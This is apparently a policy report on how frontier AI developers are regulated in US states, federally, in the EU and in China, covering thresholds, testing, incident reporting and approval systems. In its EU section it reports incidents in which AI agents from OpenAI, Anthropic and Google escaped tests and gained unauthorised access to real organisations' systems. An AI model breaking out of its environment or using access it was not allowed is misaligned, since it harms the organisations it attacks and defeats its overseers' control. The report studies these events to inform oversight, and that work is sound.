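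Anthropic itself is almost certainly still covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold, and "most" implies that some Claude models crossed it. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates training computation, guessed in reply that these include Mythos and Fable, the company's most powerful models, and probably Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore needs a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The company doesn't have to publish transparency reports or report incidents for its other models, though SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models.

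California's whistleblower rules protect employees of a frontier developer who warn about catastrophic risk from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including those trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. An Anthropic employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that Anthropic had no duty to report.

Kaplan expects the gap to grow as training methods improve. He thinks a company may eventually stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If such a company had never crossed the threshold, it would not be a frontier developer, and the three state laws would require nothing of it.

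The threshold can also cover a weaker model while missing a stronger one. In May 2026, CSIS reports, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list didn't include OpenAI's o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 149 for o3 and 137 for GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the laws would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3.

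Those estimates may be wrong, since McCandlish says outsiders have usually overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's models. This also makes enforcement harder. An inspector can weigh a batch of chemicals to check it against a legal limit, but nobody outside an AI company can measure how much computation the company used last year. The Attorney General would have to rely on the company's records or a whistleblower.

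Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, 机器之心 reports. The EU already uses that figure, and Epoch AI's list included about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26. But a lower threshold would only postpone the problem. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and less than 10^25 soon afterwards.

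A state could instead cover every general-purpose model from a company above a certain size, or base the threshold on what a model can do. Company size is easier to verify, but a law based on it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. A test of capabilities would be more accurate, but a developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, and it might have a reason to make the model perform badly on the test.

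### Federal testing before release

The federal government uses capability to define the AI models it considers most important. Its interest in these models grew after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have been close to premarket approval.

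President Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing system, which works in three steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
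3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order makes the third step voluntary and states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government's test concerns cyberattacks, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

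Some testing was already happening under separate agreements. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government barred Anthropic from giving people who aren't US citizens access to Mythos and Fable. It relied on export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, probably because it couldn't check every user's citizenship. The government lifted the restriction on 1 July, and Anthropic made the models available again.

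The order didn't strictly contradict the promise not to create a licensing system, because Executive Order 14409 states only that its own section on testing doesn't authorise licensing. The executive order doesn't change the government's powers under other laws.

The restriction lasted 19 days. A developer earning $10 million a day from a model would lose or postpone $190 million in sales over that period, which is 190 times California's maximum fine. No state law gives an official comparable power.

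Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No published legal rule required OpenAI to agree, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Has the government created a licensing system?

Conner (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system for AI models in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Under such a system, no law requires permission, but the government can in practice stop or delay a release.

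The argument for this description is that refusing to cooperate is risky, even though a company may decline the government's invitation to submit its model for testing. The Commerce Department has shown that it can cut off foreign customers' access to a leading model without a new law or a trial, so a company with customers around the world would be taking a large risk if it released a powerful model against the government's wishes. If every sensible company therefore waits for the government's agreement, the system works like licensing, regardless of what the executive order calls it.

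One argument against this view is that a company can release a model without consulting the government and break no licensing rule, whereas a drug company that did the same would be selling an illegal product. Export controls are also narrower in purpose. They apply to foreign access, so a developer could in principle keep serving American citizens. One order and one request, both in mid-2026, don't establish that the government reviews every important model. Developers have released stronger models since then, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

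The disagreement is hard to settle because the government hasn't published its testing framework. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The release of later models could mean that the government didn't review them, or that it did and was satisfied.

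The June order is more like grounding an aircraft than certifying a new one. The government has shown that it can pull an AI model from use, but it has not openly claimed the power to approve models before release. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the government's ability to stop a release, but there isn't yet enough public evidence that developers routinely need permission.

An informal system can also be harder on companies than a formal one. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants, roughly how long a decision should take and how to challenge a refusal. An AI developer has no public standard to meet and no deadline after which it can assume the government is satisfied. Officials might favour a company with good political connections, and the public would struggle to tell. The system also offers little assurance of safety, because outsiders cannot see which dangers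 the government tested for or what it would do if a model failed.

### The White House accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September 2026, the White House reached a voluntary agreement on AI. The same day, opponents blocked a bill that would have required government review of frontier models.

A company can refuse to join a voluntary accord or leave it later, and a new administration can abandon it. A mandatory review would have legally bound every developer it covered, including any the government had never heard of.

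Such a review could work as premarket notification or premarket approval, depending on whether a developer had to wait for a positive decision. Either would be stricter than the state laws, which let the developer decide when a model is ready.

### Attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended sending less federal AI funding to states with burdensome rules.

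In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and again threatened to withhold funding. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the administration recommended that Congress pass a light national law to replace burdensome state ones. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or a court to do it.

Developers can reasonably complain that the rules differ between states. A company may have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, using different forms. But the California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common regulatory model. A developer that met the shortest deadline and passed the Illinois audit would satisfy most of the requirements in all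 three states.

California and Illinois have also planned for a federal law. Both let a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. In Illinois, the federal rules must also include comparable independent audits. Congress could still override both state laws completely, and by its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

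A national law could make regulation stricter or looser. If it copied the Illinois audit requirement, developers would face stricter rules in 47 states and slightly different ones in the other three. If it overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would have no specific safety duties anywhere in the country.

### The position in December 2026

Only California's frontier AI law is fully in force. New York's and most of Illinois's first requirements begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require safety frameworks or audits until a year later. Michigan and Massachusetts are considering similar bills. Michigan's would cover cheaper models than the other states' measures do. It would apply to models that took at least $5 million of computation, if the developer had also spent at least $100 million on computation for its models over the previous year.

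California is still adding to its system. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the state will certify independent AI auditors and must have a full registry of them by January 2029, but the new laws don't require anyone to audit a model. On 18 November, the governor's office announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

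Some of the strongest checks remain voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them test models before release, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic also said in November that it would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. No American law requires either step, and the companies could drop both.

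The 10^26 threshold may be the first part of the state laws to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which models are covered. The legislature would have to act on the recommendation for the law to change.

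## What must frontier AI developers do in the European Union?

The European Union regulates frontier AI mainly through the AI Act, a law that applies in all 27 member countries. Developers can release a model without approval, but their duties are broader than in any American state. The European Commission enforces the rules and can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. It has had the power to fine them only since 2 August 2026, and by early December it had not fined any AI developer.

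### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, and the lower tier covers many models far below the frontier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The stricter tier normally begins at 10^25 operations, 100 times as many.

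The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for the developers of all these models:

- Keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do.
- Have a policy for following EU copyright law, including a way to respect copyright holders who opt out of having their work used.
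- Publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Nobody has to approve the technical documentation. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, use and change, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model falls into the stricter tier.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

The stricter tier covers systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack.

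Systemic risk is broader than California's "catastrophic risk", which requires a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, an annotated copy of the law, covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of victims.

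The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the deadline can pass while the model is still in training. The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the extra duties apply if the Commission disagrees.

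The Commission can also designate a smaller model, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its *AI Scientific Panel* of 60 independent experts. The Commission says a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive.

Designation lets the EU regulate leading models that fall below the compute thresholds, which the American state laws do not. If better training methods let a company build such a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, it would be below every threshold, but the Commission could still bring it into the stricter tier if it found out about the model and showed that it was capable enough. The developer should arguably notify the Commission anyway, because the legal test is about capabilities and the threshold only creates a presumption, but companies can dispute a model's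 capabilities more easily than the number of operations used to train it.

### No approval before release

No developer needs the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, however capable it is. For systemic-risk models, the Act requires only a form of premarket notification.

This notification requirement is mild because the Act sets no waiting period. An American infant formula maker has to give the FDA 90 days' notice of a new recipe. In the EU, new drugs and aircraft need approval, and even a company registering an ordinary industrial chemical usually waits three weeks before making or importing it.

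### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods but doesn't specify which tests to run or what result would be too dangerous. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides some of this detail. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with developers and others. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a Safety and Security chapter that applies only to systemic-risk models.

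Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer first writes a safety framework. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers of danger, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. As in California, developers choose where to set the tiers, though the AI Office can challenge a framework it finds inadequate.

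The developer then applies the framework to each new model in a Model Report. The report describes the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should receive it by the day of release. But if the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. People could then be using the model for three weeks before the regulator saw all the evidence. The FDA usually studies the evidence on a new drug for about ten months before anyone can buy the drug.

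Developers must also have independent outside experts test a systemic-risk model, with two exceptions. They can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. They can also skip it if they can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable.

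The exception for developers that can't find an outside evaluator could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. A developer that offered little time or poor access might also find no one willing to do the work. Where outside testing does happen, it goes further than the Illinois audit, because the evaluators test the model itself rather than checking whether the company followed its own framework. But a bad result doesn't automatically stop a release, since the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

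The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The Act itself requires a report only "without undue delay".

| Serious incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

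The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The EU's deadlines for reporting deaths and injuries are longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow for most incidents, but the EU rules cover more kinds of harm, and a single death can be enough to require a report. If a European teenager died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and the developer had good reason to think that the chatbot contributed, the developer would probably have to report the death. California's law probably wouldn't require a report.

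### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission said in 2026 that most developers of the most advanced models had signed.

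The Act applies equally to companies that don't sign the Code. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while Meta, which hasn't signed, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. It must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would require the authorities to assume that a company complied until they had evidence that it didn't. Official European technical standards would create that presumption, once they existed. Until then, a company could follow the Code and still face a claim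 that it had broken the Act, although the Commission would find it awkward to punish a developer for following a code it had endorsed.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents and information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It says it will usually begin with technical discussions and use these powers if those fail.

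The European Commission has broad power to test models. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and anything else that the company's employees can use. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record the testing. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train later models to answer them well. Outside experts can run the tests, but the Commission must check their independence, including any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

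In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the developer broke the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is similar to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, and no American state law on frontier AI gives an official a comparable power. The conditions for using the power are published, and a developer can challenge its use in court.

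The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, it would be

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

or about 11 days of turnover. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. California's maximum of $1 million for each violation is tiny by comparison.

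Suppose that skipping a test would save the company €10 million. If the Commission always imposed the maximum fine of €1.2 billion, it would have to catch 1 violation in 120 for the expected fine to equal the saving. But the Commission is unlikely to fine a company that much for one missing test. If it imposed €60 million instead, it would have to catch 1 violation in 6.

To impose a fine, the Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so liability isn't strict. The Commission can fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the safety rules. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission generally has five years from the violation to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

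The chance of detecting a violation depends on the AI Office's staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. That is a lot of staff for the few companies that make systemic-risk models, whereas the FDA has one food investigator for every 174 domestic facilities. But not all of the AI Office's safety staff are inspectors, and testing a frontier model takes much more specialised work than inspecting a food facility. The AI Office can also learn about violations from businesses that build products on a model, because the Act lets them file complaints about the model's developer.

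### The first investigations

The first major cases concern tests that went wrong. OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face and other organisations in July 2026. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers test models in environments the models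 can't break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, although the decision could slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The Commission had also asked whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU.

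Google disclosed a similar incident in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model guessed passwords and other credentials and got into the systems of three real companies, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Bloomberg's report didn't mention a planned investigation of Google.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The Commission may have trouble punishing OpenAI or Anthropic for these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the Act does not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test, however much damage it does.

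The main counterargument is that developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, under the text in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The word "development" would add little if the duties covered nothing before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

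Lawyers who favour the exemption could reply that "development" refers to risks that begin in training and remain in the finished product. For example, a developer might accidentally train a model to deceive its users, which could cause harm after release. Under this reading, the developer would have to look for the flaw before selling the model, but the Act wouldn't regulate the tests themselves.

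The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. The agents reached real computer systems, but an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission's case may depend heavily on which models were involved. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that attacked Hugging Face. If a company was already selling a model at the time of the incident, it would find it hard to argue that the model was still in research before release. If the company released the model later, the Commission could ask whether the company took the escape seriously in its risk assessment for that release. The Commission's case would be weakest for a model that the company never sold.

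If the exemption covers such models, a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without having to assess its risks under the AI Act. California is stricter on this point because its reporting duties also cover internal use.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it. The amendments kept the core rules for general-purpose models, including the 10^25 threshold and the requirements on notification, risk assessment and incidents. But they removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, so the Code remains voluntary.

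The changes matter more for products that developers build on their own models, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office, rather than national authorities, now supervises most of these products. It can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, but only at sites in the EU. This power doesn't extend to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be about €5.5 million a day.

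Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that people can easily use to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, unless the developer has adequate safeguards. The ban covers general-purpose chatbots and image generators as well as apps built to make such images.

### Stricter checks for some uses of AI

The Act comes closer to traditional product regulation for AI uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

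Developers of hiring software can do this assessment themselves, so it isn't premarket approval. For some other systems, including certain kinds of face recognition, an independent body must agree that the system complies before anyone can sell it. If OpenAI built such a system on its own model, the Commission would be responsible for the assessment and would appoint an independent body to do it. OpenAI could still release the underlying model without anyone's approval.

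## What must frontier AI developers do in China?

China checks AI models more strictly before release than the United States or the European Union does. A company generally needs a government filing number to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and officials test the model before they issue one. Most of the tests concern political and other sensitive content. They do not measure whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon.

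### How a chatbot reaches the public

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other regulators in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

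Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". The rules don't define these phrases. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the phrases cover all AI services open to the public, wherever the developer is based. There is no computation threshold, so a start-up's chatbot goes through the same process as DeepSeek's.

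A company with its own model has to take four steps, some of which can overlap:

1. It tests the model and writes a security assessment.
2. It files its algorithm on a CAC website, with its business licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, a self-assessment and a short summary for the public.
3. It takes the model to the CAC's local office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials test the model and discuss it with the company, often more than once.
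4. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC. If the model passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

Businesses that connect to a model that already has a filing number only have to register their application, according to the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Local CAC offices handle these registrations. This is a little like the rule for generic drugs, whose makers can rely on the approval of the original medicine.

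Beijing's officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly through one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Filing may take longer elsewhere in China, but two months is short compared with an FDA review of a new drug.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The agency therefore accepted about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026.

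There is no public data on how often officials refuse a filing or send it back. The CAC lists only the services that succeeded, and Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check what companies submit. Even a low refusal rate would reveal little about how strict the review is, because officials and developers can keep working on a model until it passes, much as the FAA and manufacturers do with a new aircraft.

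### The test behind the filing

Companies base their security assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark companies have to meet in practice. Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

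The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information.
- Nine kinds of discrimination, such as by sex, age or ethnicity.
- Five commercial violations, such as copying protected work or revealing trade secrets.
- Seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to someone's physical or mental health.
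- Two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in sensitive uses such as medical information.

A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk and must update it at least once a month. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question.

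Before collecting training data from a website or other source, the developer must check a sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the developer can't use the source. The developer must also filter all the data it collects, and testers check the result.

Suppose that a company tests a new text chatbot and gets the results in the table.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Chatbot's result | Outcome |
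|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 945 (94.5%) | Pass |
| Refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | Pass |
| Refuses questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | 21 (7%) | Fail |
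| Clean training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% | 3,880 (97%) | Pass |
| Clean training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% | 98.4% | Pass |

The chatbot doesn't comply, because it refused 21 acceptable questions and the limit is 15. The company could make the model less cautious and test it again, but the chatbot would fail a different check if it answered just four more of the questions it should refuse.

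The 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before the service's filters remove anything, which may explain why a government worried about political content didn't set it higher. Under the standard, companies must also build a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, update it every week and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content.

### Is filing the same as approval?

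The Chinese word for filing, *beian*, means putting something on record, and part of the process is simply notification. Under a rule quoted in the Guangzhou guide, companies must file a service's algorithm within ten working days after the service starts. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the stricter part of the process, the in-person consultations and testing that a new model goes through.

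In practice, though, filing a model works as premarket approval. Pi and colleagues classify it that way because a company can't legally launch its service without a filing number. Some app stores also refuse to list an AI app that lacks an algorithm filing number. Officials describe the process as approval too. When Mercedes-Benz filed the model behind its in-car assistant, the city of Beijing recommended it and several national authorities reviewed it. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) called the model "approved for operation".

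Companies have also held back products until they had a filing or registration number. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public in 2023 only after the government approved its filing, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024). Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, but the CAC did not announce its registration for iPhones in China until July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (Sellers, 2026). Regulation may not explain the whole delay, because Apple also needed local partners, which *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) identifies as Baidu and Alibaba.

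The closest parallel among the older industries is the American system for new chemicals, where a "notice" also works as an application for approval. But the EPA has a legal deadline and publishes its outcomes, while China publishes neither a deadline for its review nor a refusal rate.

China also approves services more than each new version of a model. DeepSeek's first entry in the algorithm register appeared in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. By November 2025 it had only two entries, although it had released several more models. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and under the national standard they are to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. But the standard doesn't require them to wait for officials to test the new version. An aircraft manufacturer that redesigned a wing would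 need the FAA's approval before selling the modified aircraft.

### What escapes the filing system

Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Interim Measures cover services for the public, not research or internal use. A developer could therefore train a model far more capable than any of its public ones and use it for years to write code or design new models without filing anything. California's reporting duties cover internal use, so its law is stricter on this point than China's main AI rules.

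The Interim Measures would not require a Chinese laboratory to seek permission before testing an experimental agent like the one that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026. If such an agent escaped, the authorities could still act under general laws against hacking.

Services that a Chinese company offers only abroad, or only to its own staff, also fall outside the Measures. It is less clear whether the Measures cover downloadable models. The national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interface, which doesn't obviously describe a developer that only publishes its model's weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all publish weights, but they also run public chatbots, so they have to deal with the CAC anyway.

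China has an ethics review process that applies broadly to AI systems and models, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a study of AI agent safety. This process may cover earlier stages of development than filing does, because an ethics committee can review a project before there is a product to file, much as a review board does with a drug trial. But the process doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model's capabilities may be.

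### Severe risks

None of the 31 risks in the testing standard concerns chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks by the model itself, or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would still count against a model. For example, a tester could classify a recipe for a nerve agent as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or endangering someone's health.

Even so, the pass marks are a poor way to catch rare but very dangerous answers. The question bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism out of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about

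1,000 × (50 ÷ 2,000) = 25

A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer to all 25 and was otherwise perfect would score 97.5 percent, above the pass mark of 90 percent. The test of refusals has the same weakness. It requires at least 20 questions on terrorism out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96 percent, above the pass mark of 95 percent.

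The officials who test a model might reject it anyway, and the standard separately requires companies to refuse obviously extreme questions. But while an average score suits problems such as offensive language, where fewer bad answers mean less harm, it is a poor test for weapons, because one correct set of instructions may be enough to build one. The EU's Code of Practice instead treats each severe risk separately.

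CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, a summary of the Chinese standards up to December 2025, attributes them to the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also says that companies in a hurry to release new models are unlikely to follow them closely. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China's pre-release assessments, monitoring and duty to respond quickly to problems could be extended to more severe threats. China already has offices that receive models before launch, officials who test them and a way to keep them off the market. American states have none of these, so China could add a test for biological weapons risk more easily than California could.

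China's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025. The framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Article 20 directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation", in the translation that *Boiling the Frog* quotes. This gives regulators a mandate to write stricter rules but doesn't require developers to do anything. No Chinese law yet requires a developer to publish a safety framework or set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as California's does.

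### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One label must be visible or audible to people, and another must be in the file's metadata, where software can read it. The Standardization Administration of China's mandatory national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), specifies how to apply both labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China regulates AI output more completely than any other regime it compares, but that its rules do not cover agents.

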